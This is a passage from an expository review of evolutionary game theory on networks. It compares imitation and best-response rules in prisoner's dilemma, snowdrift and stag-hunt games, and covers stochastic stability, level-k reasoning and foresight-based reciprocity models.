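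The thresholds differed much more. In five networks of political collaboration, cooperation was favoured only when the multiplication factor divided by the average group size exceeded a threshold. This threshold averaged 0.10 under the group-based rule, 0.85 when players favoured success at both stages, and 1.21 when they looked only at individuals. A ratio above 1 means, roughly, that contributors get back more than they put in, so contributing is already in their own interest.

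## Choosing the best reply to neighbours' last moves

A copier can mistake a neighbour's good position for a good strategy. A player who compares the payoffs of its own two options cannot, and in the prisoner's dilemma this ends cooperation on every network. If n of a player's k neighbours cooperate, switching from defection to cooperation changes its payoff by

$$n(1-T) + (k-n)S.$$

Both 1 − T and S are negative, so the change is a loss for every n and k. Each player therefore defects the first time it revises its move and keeps defecting. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, derive the same result.

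In the donation game, cooperating lowers the payoff of a player with k neighbours by k times the cost of helping, whatever the neighbours do. A cooperator deep inside a cluster gains as much by defecting as one at the edge, so clustering does not protect cooperation. A few players still cooperate because their choices are noisy. Under the logit rule, with four neighbours, a cost of 1 and a noise level of K = 1, players cooperate 1.8% of the time.

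Nowak and May's payoffs are a marginal exception because S = 0. A cooperator whose neighbours all defect earns 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no reason to switch. Scattered cooperators can remain, but no two can be neighbours.

### Two opposite findings about the snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, so cooperation never disappears among best-responding players. Researchers disagreed about whether having fixed neighbours makes these players cooperate more.

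Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that a lattice usually lowers cooperation in this game. Suppose that getting home is worth b to each driver, and that clearing the road costs c in labour, which the drivers share if both shovel. Dividing every payoff by what each driver earns when both shovel gives

$$T = 1+u, \qquad S = 1-u, \qquad u = \frac{c}{2b-c}.$$

The ratio u rises with the cost of shovelling. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − u.

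Hauert and Doebeli's players copied their neighbours using a rule close to proportional imitation, described in EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of online tutorials. All the neighbours who earned more than a player compete to replace its strategy, and their chances rise with the difference in earnings. Under this rule, cooperators form compact clusters in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the snowdrift game they form small clusters and thin filaments. These shapes expose them to many defectors, and they die out when u is large.

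A year later, Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, kept the game and the lattice but had players choose the best reply. Cooperation now survived at every u between 0 and 1. With eight neighbours, about 70% of players cooperated at u = 0.2 and about 30% at u = 0.8. In a well-mixed population, the shares are 80% and 20%, so the lattice reduced cooperation when shovelling took little effort and increased it when shovelling took a lot. The starting share of cooperators made little difference.

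A lone cooperator among defectors shows why the two rules differ. At u = 0.8, it earns 0.2 from each of its eight neighbours, or 1.6 in total, while each neighbour earns 1.8 from it. A copier sees its neighbours doing better and may switch to defecting, which then earns it nothing. A best-responding player keeps cooperating because 1.6 is more than the 0 it would earn by defecting.

The lattice still has an effect under best response because the number of cooperating neighbours is always a whole number. A player cooperates if fewer than 8(1 − u) of its eight neighbours do, so the outcome changes only when u passes a multiple of 1/8. Sysi-Aho and colleagues found that cooperation falls in steps as u rises.

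When u is above 7/8, a player cooperates only if none of its neighbours does. Once the population has settled, every defector must therefore have a cooperator next to it. Each cooperator has only eight neighbours, so at least one player in nine, or 11%, cooperates, compared with 5% in a well-mixed population with u = 0.95. When u is below 1/8, every cooperator must likewise have a defecting neighbour, so at least 11% of players defect, compared with 5% in a well-mixed population with u = 0.05.

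EvoLudo calls the harmful effect of space in the snowdrift game "very robust" because it persists when the timing of updates or the shape of the lattice changes. But players still copy one another under those changes. Hauert (2006) acknowledged in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* that the size of spatial effects depends heavily on the update mechanism, but the three rules he compared all spread strategies by copying or reproduction.

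Roca and colleagues settled the matter in 2009 by rerunning both sets of simulations with the same lattice and starting mix. They reproduced both results, then extended the simulations from the single line of games that the two groups had studied to the whole range of T and S. Across all snowdrift games in that range, proportional imitation on the lattice lowers average cooperation. Best response keeps the average the same as in a well-mixed population, because gains in some games cancel losses in others.

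### From an even start, the network hardly matters

Roca and colleagues then tested best response on lattices, on random networks with equal and unequal numbers of links, on small-world networks, and on two kinds of scale-free network. These networks range from low to high clustering and from equal to very unequal numbers of neighbours. For comparison, they simulated a population in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

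In each round, a player revised its move with probability 0.1. If everyone revised at once, a population of defectors in a snowdrift game would keep switching together between cooperation and defection. Lowering the probability to 0.01, updating players one at a time, or running the simulations ten times longer did not change the results.

When half the players cooperated at the start, best-responding players reached practically the same outcome on every network as in a well-mixed population, both game by game and on average. The only exceptions were small differences in the steps in the snowdrift game. Copiers, by contrast, cooperate far more in stag hunts on the eight-neighbour lattice, and in snowdrift games on scale-free networks, than in a well-mixed population. Best-responding players averaged about 50% cooperation in both cases.

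Hubs lose their influence because their high payoffs no longer attract imitators. A best-responding neighbour treats a hub like any other cooperator or defector. Roca and colleagues suggest that people in economic settings probably behave more like best responders than imitators. If so, findings from copying models may not apply to them.

Although the outcomes hardly differ, the number of possible resting states depends on the network. Xia and colleagues counted these states in networks of 30 players and found that small changes in the links could increase the number of states many times.

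One of their examples, a chain of hubs, shows how this happens in a stag hunt. The two hubs at the ends have four followers each, and the others have three. A follower's only neighbour is its hub, so its best reply is always to match that hub. Every hub has five neighbours, including the hubs next to it. If its followers match it, at least 60% of its neighbours cooperate when it cooperates, and at most 40% do when it defects. If the game's tipping point lies between 40% and 60%, each hub can keep its action whatever the other hubs do. Ten hubs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 resting states, while a well-mixed population has only two stable ones.

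The network also affects how long players take to settle. Xia and colleagues found that as the average distance between players grows, players take longer to settle when the best reply is to match their neighbours, and less time when it is to do the opposite. These findings are compatible with those of Roca and colleagues, who measured where populations end up from random starts. A network can have many resting states that populations rarely reach from such starts.

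### How cooperation advances in the stag hunt

Starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors is a special case. When Roca and colleagues repeated the simulations starting with one-third or two-thirds cooperators, the lattice changed the outcome of many stag hunts.

In a well-mixed population, a higher starting share of cooperators exceeds the tipping point in more games. Of the stag hunts in the range that Roca and colleagues studied, a quarter end in cooperation if cooperators start as one-third of the population, half if they start as one-half, and three-quarters if they start as two-thirds. On lattices where each player has four or six neighbours, about half ended in cooperation from all three starting shares.

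The reason is how the borders between cooperators and defectors move. The diagram shows a kink in such a border on part of an eight-neighbour lattice. The small letters mark the defector and the cooperator at the kink.

```
C C C D D
C C C D D
C C C d D
C C C c D
C C C C D
```

Consider first a flat border, with no kink. A defector on it has three cooperating and five defecting neighbours, so it switches to cooperation if

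$$3 + 5S > 3T, \quad \text{that is, if } S > \tfrac{3}{5}(T-1).$$

A cooperator on the flat border has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours. It switches to defection if

$$5 + 3S < 5T, \quad \text{that is, if } S < \tfrac{5}{3}(T-1).$$

Between these two values of S, neither player wants to switch and the border stays where it is.

At the kink, both marked players have four cooperating and four defecting neighbours. The defector switches if 4 + 4S > 4T, or S > T − 1, and the cooperator switches if S < T − 1. One of them therefore always switches unless S = T − 1. If the defector switches, the kink moves up one place and the next defector has the same mix of neighbours. Cooperation spreads along the border in this way until the column is full of cooperators and the border is flat again.

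By definition, cooperation is risk-dominant when S > T − 1. The lattice makes no difference from an even start because a well-mixed player then faces equal numbers of cooperators and defectors on average, as a player at a kink does. The same condition therefore decides the outcome. Any other start changes the condition for a well-mixed population but not the one at a kink.

All these conditions compare a player's local share of cooperators with the tipping point. The table gives that share for each type of border.

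| | Eight neighbours | Four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Defector on a flat border | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Cooperator on a flat border | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| Either player at a kink | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Defector on a diagonal border | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Cooperator on a diagonal border | 5/8 | 1/2 |

### A low start that succeeds and a high start that fails

Roca and colleagues illustrate the process with T = 0.2 and S = −0.6, for which the tipping point is 0.43. A well-mixed population that starts with one-third cooperators ends up with none. On an eight-neighbour lattice with the same start, about 26% of players have at least four cooperating neighbours, which makes cooperation their best reply. In the simulation, isolated cooperators soon disappeared and only the denser groups survived.

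The surviving groups then grew at their kinks. A defector at a kink earns 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and would earn 4 − 4 × 0.6 = 1.6 by cooperating, so it switches. A defector on a flat border earns 0.6 and would earn 0 by cooperating, so it keeps defecting. In the run that Roca and colleagues show, on a lattice of 100 by 100 players, every player eventually cooperated.

Other runs stopped partway, when all the remaining clusters had flat or diagonal sides. This did not happen on a four-neighbour lattice, because diagonal borders there move under the same condition as kinks. Roca and colleagues varied the size of the eight-neighbour lattice and found that the share of runs ending in a mixture became negligible as the lattice grew. This is probably because a stalled border starts moving again when an advancing border hits it, and a larger lattice contains more clusters whose borders can do this. Mixtures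 of cooperators and defectors in the stag hunt are therefore an effect of finite size, though real groups are also finite. A rare mistake can also restart a flat border by creating a kink.

The lattice can harm cooperation by the same mechanism. If cooperation and defection swap roles in the example, T = 0.4 and S = −0.8. The tipping point is then 0.57, so a well-mixed population that starts with two-thirds cooperators reaches full cooperation. On the lattice, a cooperator at a kink earns 4 − 4 × 0.8 = 0.8 but would earn 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 by defecting. Defection therefore spreads along the borders, and the population can end up earning 0 per encounter instead of 1. Under best response, then, the lattice helps cooperation from a low start only if cooperation is risk-dominant, and it harms cooperation from a high start if defection is risk-dominant.

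Unconditional imitators would do better in this game. A cooperator on a flat border earns 5 − 3 × 0.8 = 2.6 and the defector opposite earns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the defector copies the cooperator. If only that defector switched, its payoff would fall to 3 − 5 × 0.8 = −1. But all the defectors along the border switch in the same round, so each then has five cooperating neighbours and earns 2.6. Best-responding players miss this gain because they assume their neighbours will not change their moves.

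Random and scale-free networks also weaken the effect of the starting density of cooperators under best response, but less than lattices do. When one-third of players started as cooperators, average cooperation in the stag hunt was slightly higher on random networks than in a well-mixed population, and slightly higher again on scale-free networks. When two-thirds did, the effect reversed. Roca and colleagues have no clear explanation, because the argument about borders doesn't apply to networks without a regular layout. They suggest that weak correlations between distant players may be responsible.

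### Adding a third option

Two recent studies add a third strategy and reach conclusions that seem to conflict. In the first, cooperation is lost when players on a lattice copy others but survives when they choose best responses. In the second, having few neighbours can prevent best-responding players from cooperating.

*Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023) adds quasi-cooperators, who make some effort, but less than full cooperators do. The table gives the row player's payoffs in one of the paper's main examples.

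| | Cooperator | Quasi-cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| **Quasi-cooperator** | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Defector** | T | T − 0.7 | 0 |

Cooperators and defectors still play a prisoner's dilemma. But when T is above 1.2, quasi-cooperators and defectors play a snowdrift game, in which each strategy is the better reply to the other.

Lee and colleagues first had players copy one another under the Fermi rule. Defectors did better on a four-neighbour lattice than in a well-mixed population. The researchers then tried 14,641 combinations of payoffs, and defectors took over in many more of them on the lattice than in the well-mixed population. The difference was greatest where quasi-cooperators and defectors played a snowdrift game. In one corner of the payoff range, where defectors gained little from quasi-cooperators and quasi-cooperators lost little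 to defectors, the lattice helped quasi-cooperators instead.

Quasi-cooperators face the same problem as Hauert and Doebeli's cooperators. With T = 1.5, a lone quasi-cooperator among four defectors earns 0.4, while each of its neighbours earns 0.8. If the quasi-cooperator copies them, its payoff falls to 0. When Lee and colleagues switched to a noisy form of best response, quasi-cooperators and full cooperators both survived across the whole range of T.

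The survival of full cooperators is weaker evidence than it seems, because the noise was high (K = 0.5). With that much noise, a player surrounded by four defectors would fully cooperate about 12% of the time, although this is its worst option. When T is above 1.6, defecting is better than fully cooperating against every type of neighbour, so only noise can keep full cooperators in the population. The result has a firmer basis at lower T, where full cooperation is the best reply to quasi-cooperators and quasi-cooperation is the best reply to defectors, so even precise optimisers have reasons to use both.

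The second study, by Takesue, adds an "individual solution" to the snowdrift game, which lets a player solve its own problem without helping anyone else. Clearing the road costs 2, or 1 each if both players share the work, and the benefit b is more than 2. The individual solution costs $c_I$, which is between 1 and 2, and gives the same payoff whatever the partner does.

| | Cooperator | Defector | Individual solution |
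|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | b − 1 | b − 2 | b − 2 |
| **Defector** | b | 0 | 0 |
| **Individual solution** | b − c_I | b − c_I | b − c_I |

If none of a player's neighbours cooperates, the individual solution is its best reply. For cooperation to survive, it must therefore be the best reply for someone with just one cooperating neighbour. With k neighbours, such a player earns (b − 1) + (k − 1)(b − 2) = kb − (2k − 1) by cooperating, b by defecting, and k(b − c_I) by using the individual solution. Cooperation is best if

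$$b > \frac{2k-1}{k-1} \quad \text{and} \quad c_I > \frac{2k-1}{k}.$$

| Neighbours | Benefit must exceed | Cost of individual solution must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.88 |

Having fewer neighbours therefore has two opposite effects on cooperation. The one cooperating neighbour makes up a larger share of the neighbourhood, so cooperation can compete with a lower-cost individual solution. But a defector earns only b, from that neighbour, while a cooperator also earns b − 2 from each of the others. With fewer others, this extra payoff is smaller, so b has to be larger to make cooperation worthwhile.

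Takesue calls this argument a heuristic because it ignores how neighbours react, but it predicted the critical values in the simulations well when players optimised precisely. It failed for well-mixed populations and, with four neighbours, when b was above 3. In the latter case, players with two cooperating neighbours prefer cooperating to defecting, and cooperation can survive even when the cost of the individual solution is below the formula's threshold. With noisier choices, populations with two neighbours per player needed a higher-cost individual solution before they cooperated much, which reduced the advantage of having few neighbours.

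Rewiring up to 15% of the links did not change the critical values. This agrees with Roca and colleagues' finding that the arrangement of links matters little under best response. The number of links does matter here, however.

If the benefit b is large enough, cooperators and defectors replace players who use the individual solution. On the four-neighbour lattice, a player keeps using it only if all four neighbours defect. Those defectors may each have three cooperating neighbours, so that they earn 3b by defecting and would earn 4b − 5 by cooperating. When b is above 5, they switch to cooperation, and the player using the individual solution then does better by cooperating too. With eight neighbours, the threshold is b = 2.6. But on a ring, where each player has two neighbours, about a quarter of the population kept using the individual solution even at high b.

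The two studies conflict partly because they compare different things. Lee and colleagues compare best response with copying on the same lattice. Takesue compares populations of best responders that differ in how many neighbours each player has, and finds that cooperation requires a larger benefit when players have only a few. In his earlier simulations with copiers, by contrast, networks widened the range of payoffs in which cooperators survived.

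The games also differ in the best reply to a neighbourhood of defectors. In Lee and colleagues' example, it is quasi-cooperation, which gives the neighbours something and makes full cooperation worthwhile for others. In Takesue's game, it is the individual solution, which gives the neighbours nothing. Once everyone uses the individual solution, a player who switches to cooperation earns b − 2 per neighbour instead of b − c_I, so no best-responding player will switch first.

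## Which equilibrium wins in stag hunts when players make rare mistakes

A population can leave an equilibrium if enough players switch by mistake, even when no player gains by switching alone. Economists model this by letting players follow their update rule in most rounds but take some other action with a small probability ε. Such departures could be slips, deliberate experiments or the choices of newcomers who don't know the history of play (Weidenholzer, 2010, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*). With these mistakes, a population playing a stag hunt moves back and forth between full cooperation and full defection, and the starting density of cooperators doesn't affect how much time it spends in each in the long run.

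Moves between the two equilibria become rarer as the mistake probability ε shrinks, but at different rates. A move that takes m simultaneous mistakes has a probability roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^m$. When ε is close to zero, the population therefore spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave. Theorists call that equilibrium stochastically stable.

### Ten mistakes against twenty

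*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) applies this method to a finite population in which everyone plays everyone else. In the stag hunt with T = 0.6 and S = −0.8, the tipping point is two-thirds, so in a population of 30, a best-responding player cooperates only if at least 20 of the other 29 do. Starting from full defection, 20 players have to cooperate by mistake before cooperation becomes the best response for the rest, whereas starting from full cooperation, only 10 have to defect by mistake before defection does.

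Ten mistakes from full cooperation, or 20 from full defection, bring the population to the same state of 20 cooperators and 10 defectors. A defector there has 20 cooperating partners and wants to cooperate, while a cooperator has only 19 and wants to defect, so the outcome depends on who revises their choice first. Because it takes half as many mistakes to reach this state from cooperation as from defection, the population defects in the long run, even though everyone would earn more under full cooperation.

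The same reasoning applies to any stag hunt in a large enough population. Switching to the risk-dominant equilibrium requires fewer than half the players to err, while switching away from it requires more than half to err. Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 with a different model, in which players come from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and best-respond to an incomplete sample of past play.

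However, the long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive. If ε is 1% and everyone revises in every round, so that mistakes cannot build up, ten or more of the 30 cooperators make a mistake in the same round about once in four trillion rounds. The wait grows with the population. Kandori and colleagues recognised this problem, and Weidenholzer repeats their example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient but which has too many users for independent mistakes to displace it in any reasonable time. In practice, a large well-mixed population stays in whichever equilibrium its starting density led to.

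Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait can be much shorter when players best-respond to a few neighbours. If the 30 players are on a ring, each plays only with the two beside it. When one cooperator defects by mistake, its neighbours each have one cooperating and one defecting partner, so they would earn 0.6 by defecting and 0.2 by cooperating. If they revise before the lone defector switches back, defection spreads around the ring. Returning to full cooperation takes at least 15 mistakes, because any two adjacent defectors keep defecting and convert the players next to them. With ε at 1%, at least one player errs in about a quarter of all rounds. Local interaction therefore leads to the same equilibrium, but the wait no longer grows with the population.

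### Which mistakes players make

These counts assume that mistakes are equally likely in both equilibria. James Bergin and Barton Lipman objected that people may experiment more when they are dissatisfied. Suppose defectors err once in 100 rounds, but contented cooperators only once in a million. The chance that ten particular cooperators err together is 10⁻⁶⁰, while the chance that twenty particular defectors do so is 10⁻⁴⁰. Cooperation now wins when everyone plays everyone. It still loses on the ring, because a single mistake by a cooperator is far more likely than 15 simultaneous mistakes by defectors.

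Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong found another weakness. Adding an action nobody would deliberately choose can reverse the result. For example, a third action could be terrible for whoever takes it, and also give a defecting partner −50 and a cooperating partner −25. If one of the 30 players takes it by mistake while the others defect, each defector faces 28 defectors and this one player. Defecting now earns −50 in total and cooperating earns −47.4, so one mistake is enough to make everyone else prefer to cooperate, where twenty were needed before. Weidenholzer reports that in large populations with local interaction, the risk-dominant equilibrium survives this objection too, because one player's mistake affects only its neighbours.

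### Copying in random pairs

The players in Kandori and colleagues' original model copy the strategy that earned more on average, although economists usually present the result as one about best response. The difference hardly matters when everyone plays everyone. In the 30-player example, copiers need 21 mistakes to move from defection to cooperation, while best responders need 20, and both need 10 to move back.

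Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, kept this kind of copying but had players meet in random pairs. Players copy the strategy with the higher average payoff in the games actually played. In the long run, the population reaches the efficient equilibrium, even when the other one is risk-dominant.

Suppose that all 30 players defect and two cooperate by mistake. They have a 1 in 29 chance of meeting each other. If they do, each earns 1, while every defector earns 0, so everyone who revises copies them. For the way back, the best case for defection is that every mistaken defector meets a cooperator and earns 0.6. With m such defectors, the cooperators' average payoff is

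$$\frac{(30-2m) - 0.8m}{30-m}.$$

This is 0.64 with five defectors and 0.55 with six, so returning to defection takes at least six mistakes. If ε is 1% and everyone revises in every round, a population of defectors switches to cooperation about once every 670 rounds, while a population of cooperators switches back about once every four million.

The copiers are imitating a pair of cooperators who got lucky. Against 27 defectors and two cooperators, a player can expect to lose about 0.68 by cooperating, so a best-responding player would defect. Anyone who copied the pair alone could expect to lose, but when everyone copies them, each player earns 1 in the next round, so all benefit from the misjudgement.

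If players copy the single highest earner instead of the strategy with the better average, cooperation is even harder to eliminate. One pair of cooperators anywhere in the population is enough to preserve it, so defectors have to break up all 15 pairs. Khan (2013), in *Coordination under Global Random Interaction and Local Imitation*, studied players who see the results of only some others. The efficient equilibrium is always stochastically stable, but on some networks the risk-dominant one is too, because players may not see anyone who did better by cooperating. Khan proved that the efficient equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one if each player observes at least four others, or if everyone observes the same number.

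Best-responding players can also reach the efficient equilibrium if they can choose where to play. Weidenholzer describes models by Jörg Oechssler and Jeffrey Ely in which the population is spread over several locations. A player surrounded by defectors can move to a location where people cooperate, so the defectors' locations empty out. If some players cannot move, cooperation and defection may both persist.

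### Copying neighbours on a ring

In 2006 Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Simon Weidenholzer found that the risk-dominant equilibrium wins under unconditional imitation on a ring where each player has one neighbour on each side. In the stag hunt above, a lone defector between two cooperators earns 1.2, while each of those cooperators earns 0.2. The cooperators don't switch, because each has another neighbour who earns 2. The defector doesn't switch either, because it earns more than both neighbours. Later mistakes can then add adjacent defectors one at a time. For cooperation to start spreading among defectors, three adjacent players have to switch by mistake at the same time, because one or two cooperators earn too little to last.

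Larger neighbourhoods can reverse the result. Suppose there are 60 players with three neighbours on each side, and only six adjacent players cooperate. The two in the middle each earn 5 − 0.8 = 4.2, while no defector can earn more than 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. The nearest defectors see the middle players and copy them, and cooperation spreads without further mistakes. Once everyone cooperates, at least 10 players would have to defect by mistake to break up every group of six. For games of this kind, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer proved that the efficient equilibrium wins if the neighbourhood and population are large enough. Their proof requires more than 4k² players, where k is the number of neighbours on each side.

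Two years later they showed that letting players see slightly further has a similar effect. In the same ring of 30, with one neighbour on each side, players can now also see the earnings of those two places away. The middle player of three adjacent cooperators earns 2, the highest possible payoff, and the nearest defectors can see it. Three mistakes are therefore enough to start the spread of cooperation, while breaking up every group of three cooperators takes at least 10.

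*When are efficient conventions selected in networks?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2021) reports about 1.12 million simulations of how these factors combine. Players were arranged in rings of 20 to 60, copied the highest earner they could see, and made mistakes 1% to 10% of the time. Cooperation became less likely when players had more potential partners or met them more often, and more likely when players could see further or the population was large compared with the neighbourhoods.

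The finding about more partners seems to contradict the 2006 proof, but most of the simulations tested cases that the proof does not cover. In a ring of 60, the proof's condition on population size allows at most three neighbours on each side, while the simulations included up to 29. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues summarise the 2006 paper as showing that larger neighbourhoods favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, but Weidenholzer's derivation shows the opposite.

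### Random graphs without mistakes

*Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* (Raducha and San Miguel, 2022) compared three rules for updating strategies on random networks where everyone has the same number of links. Half the players cooperated at the start, players updated their strategies one at a time, and nobody made mistakes. Under proportional imitation and best response, the population moved towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, whatever the number of players or links. Under unconditional imitation, the population could reach full cooperation even when defection was risk-dominant, but only with a moderate number of links. The table gives the outcomes for 1,000 unconditional imitators in a coordination game with T = −1 and S = −3, whose tipping point is 60%. The boundaries above 4 are approximate.

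| Links per player | Outcome under unconditional imitation |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | A frozen mixture |
| 4–20 | Full cooperation |
| 20–55 | Full cooperation, full defection or a frozen mixture |
| 55–100 | Full defection or a frozen mixture |
| Over 100 | Full defection |

Luck probably explains why additional links harm cooperation here, as it explains why random pairing succeeds. With eight links and an even start, about 3.5% of players have at least seven cooperating neighbours, so a few cooperators earn high payoffs and their neighbours copy them. With 100 links, nearly everyone has close to 50 cooperating neighbours. Even the highest earner then gets close to its strategy's average payoff, and defection earns more on average when the share of cooperators is below the tipping point.

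Cooperation also depends on the payoffs. With S at −4 or below, unconditional imitators never reached full cooperation at any number of links. When Raducha and San Miguel made the two equilibria equally good, unconditional imitators sometimes got stuck without agreeing on one, even with 60 links per player, while populations using the other two rules could agree with as few as four.

### Reasoning about what others will do

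In *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, Nax and Newton (2021) treated myopic best response as level 1 of level-k reasoning and proved that the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable at every level from 1 upwards. Deeper reasoning therefore does not change which equilibrium wins, even if players have different levels or their levels change at random from round to round.

Deeper reasoning need not help cooperation. In the 30-player example, it leaves the tipping point at about two-thirds of players cooperating. A level-2 player who sees 25 cooperators predicts that everyone will cooperate, and so cooperates too. A level-2 player who sees 15 predicts that everyone will defect, and so defects.

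On networks, the proof compares any pattern of moves with its mirror image, in which every player does the opposite. If defection is risk-dominant, a player who prefers to cooperate in one pattern must prefer to defect in the other. The players' predictions and the best replies to those predictions have the same bias towards defection.

Deeper reasoning can still change what happens in the short run. Two level-2 players who play only with each other change moves only by mistake, since each expects the other to match its own last move. If one cooperates and the other defects, they can remain mismatched for a long time. In the same stag hunt, a cooperator who expects cooperation loses 0.4 by defecting, while a defector who expects defection loses 0.8 by cooperating. Under the logit rule with a noise level of K = 0.1, a cooperator therefore switches in 1.8% of its revisions and a defector in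 only 0.03%, so each player defects about 98% of the time over the long run. This result depends on mistakes being rarer when they lose the player more. If all mistakes were equally likely, each player would cooperate half the time.

Players who choose at random, whom Nax and Newton call level 0, can make several states stochastically stable. In one of their examples, a level-0 player is at the centre of a star, and the other players are linked only to the centre. Level-1 players follow the centre's last move, so every combination of moves keeps recurring. Level-2 players ignore that move and predict how the centre would best respond to them, so they nearly always make the risk-dominant choice. Level-3 players behave like level 1 in this respect, and level-4 players like level 2, so the outcome depends on whether the level is odd or even, not on how high it is.

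## Planning several rounds ahead on a network

A best-responding player defects in every prisoner's dilemma because it considers only the next round. If defecting now leads its neighbours to treat it worse later, a player who looks further ahead may prefer to cooperate. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019) adds this foresight to a donation game on a network. Its model is probably the strongest case for the view that more rational players cooperate more.

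Foresight alone would not lead players to cooperate. If neighbours behave the same way whatever a player does, defection earns more in every round, and so over any number of rounds. In this model, however, cooperators temporarily stop playing with neighbours who exploit them.

### How a round works

Each player is either a cooperator or a defector. Cooperating with a neighbour lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the neighbour's by r. Defectors play with all their neighbours and always defect. Cooperators decide separately for each neighbour whether to play or abstain, and they always cooperate when they play. If either member of a pair abstains, both earn 0 from that pairing.

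After each round, every player reviews its strategy with probability δ. This update rate is 5% in most of the simulations, so a player reviews its strategy about once every 20 rounds. Cooperators use the same rate to decide when to give an exploiter another chance. A cooperator that has abstained ever since a defector exploited it will play in the t-th round afterwards with probability

$$p_t = 1 - (1-\delta)^t,$$

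which is the chance that the defector has reviewed its strategy in the meantime. With δ = 0.05, this is 5% in the next round and 40% in the tenth. Abstentions last 4.56 rounds on average. If the defector then defects again, a new abstention can begin.

A player reviewing its strategy adds up the income it expects over the next h rounds as a cooperator and as a defector, and chooses the strategy with the higher total. It infers its neighbours' strategies from how they have treated it, and assumes those strategies won't change during those rounds. It doesn't see what its neighbours earn or how many neighbours they have.

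### How far ahead players must look

A cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperate will defect if h = 1, as any best-responding player would. If h = 2, it expects 8(r − 1) from cooperating in both rounds. Defecting would bring 4r in the first round but only 0.2r in the second, because each neighbour would then abstain with probability 95%. The player therefore keeps cooperating if r is above 2.11.

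Over a very long horizon, the decision depends on how often a persistent defector manages to exploit a persistent cooperator. Let P be the probability of this in any one round, and let $k_C$ be the number of cooperators among the player's k neighbours. A cooperator earns r − 1 per round from each cooperating neighbour and, with probability P, loses 1 to each defecting neighbour. A defector earns r from each cooperating neighbour, but only with probability P. Cooperation is the better choice if

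$$k_C(r-1) - (k-k_C)P > k_C\,rP,$$

which rearranges to

$$r > 1 + \frac{k}{k_C}\cdot\frac{P}{1-P}, \qquad P = \frac{\sqrt{4\delta-3\delta^2}-\delta}{2(1-\delta)}.$$

Cooperators keep cooperating and defectors switch to cooperation under the same condition. With δ = 0.05, P is about 0.205, so a player with one cooperating neighbour out of four cooperates if r is above 2.03, and a player with one out of eight cooperates if r is above 3.06. These thresholds rise with the number of neighbours, as in the older rule for copiers, but they are lower than that rule's thresholds of 4 and 8.

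The formula for P slightly overstates the risk of exploitation. If abstentions last 4.56 rounds on average, a defector exploits the same cooperator about once every 5.56 rounds, or 18% of the time. Using this figure would lower the two thresholds to about 1.9 and 2.8.

Shorter horizons require a larger r. The table applies the model's forecasting equations with δ = 0.05 to two kinds of player. The defector in the last column exploited its one cooperating neighbour in the round just played.

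| Horizon h | Cooperator with only cooperating neighbours stays if r exceeds | Defector with one cooperating neighbour out of four switches if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never stays | Never switches |
| 2 | 2.11 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 4.1 |
| No limit | 1.26 | 2.03 |

The defector's thresholds are high because its cooperating neighbour will probably abstain for several rounds, whatever the defector does. If the neighbour has already abstained for four rounds, it is likely to return sooner, and the threshold for h = 2 falls from 13.2 to 5.1.

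Dercole and colleagues proved that for any horizon of at least two rounds, two neighbouring cooperators are enough to bring a network to full cooperation, provided r is large enough. They also found that a longer horizon lowers the value of r that guarantees this. Only the horizon changes in this comparison, not the players' information or available strategies, so the extra cooperation comes from foresight.

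Abstention is just as necessary. If cooperators never abstained, P would be 1 and no value of r would be large enough. Longer abstentions generally help. In the simulations, raising their average length from 4.56 to 6.90 rounds made it easier for cooperation to spread, and reducing it to 2.91 made it harder. But Dercole and colleagues point out in their supplement that the value of r that guarantees full cooperation grows without limit as abstentions become permanent. Cooperators who never forgave would refuse to play even with a defector who had switched to cooperating, so no defector would gain by switching.

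### Starting with ten cooperators

The simulations used 1,000 players on lattices, rings, random networks and a complete network, in which everyone plays with everyone else. The random networks were either scale-free or gave players similar numbers of links. Runs began with 1% or 50% cooperators and lasted up to 10,000 rounds, long enough for each player to review its strategy about 500 times. The researchers ran each setting 100 times.

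On every network, cooperators always died out if r was below one threshold and always took over if it was above another. Both thresholds fell as h rose from 2 to 5. When r was between the thresholds, most runs that began with 1% cooperators still ended in full cooperation or full defection. On the four-neighbour lattice, 47.5% of these runs reached full cooperation and 51.7% reached full defection, as Dercole and colleagues reported in the 2018 version of the study. Runs that began with 50% cooperators reached either outcome less often, partly because they changed more slowly. On the complete network, they stayed at 50% cooperators when r was between the thresholds.

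Ten cooperators placed at random on this lattice rarely have a cooperating neighbour, and an isolated cooperator switches to defection the first time it reviews its strategy. But there is a 78% chance that at least one of its four neighbours will review first (86% with eight neighbours). If r is large enough, that neighbour switches to cooperation, and each of the two then has a reason to keep cooperating. Cooperation spread at lower values of r when the initial cooperators were placed in pairs.

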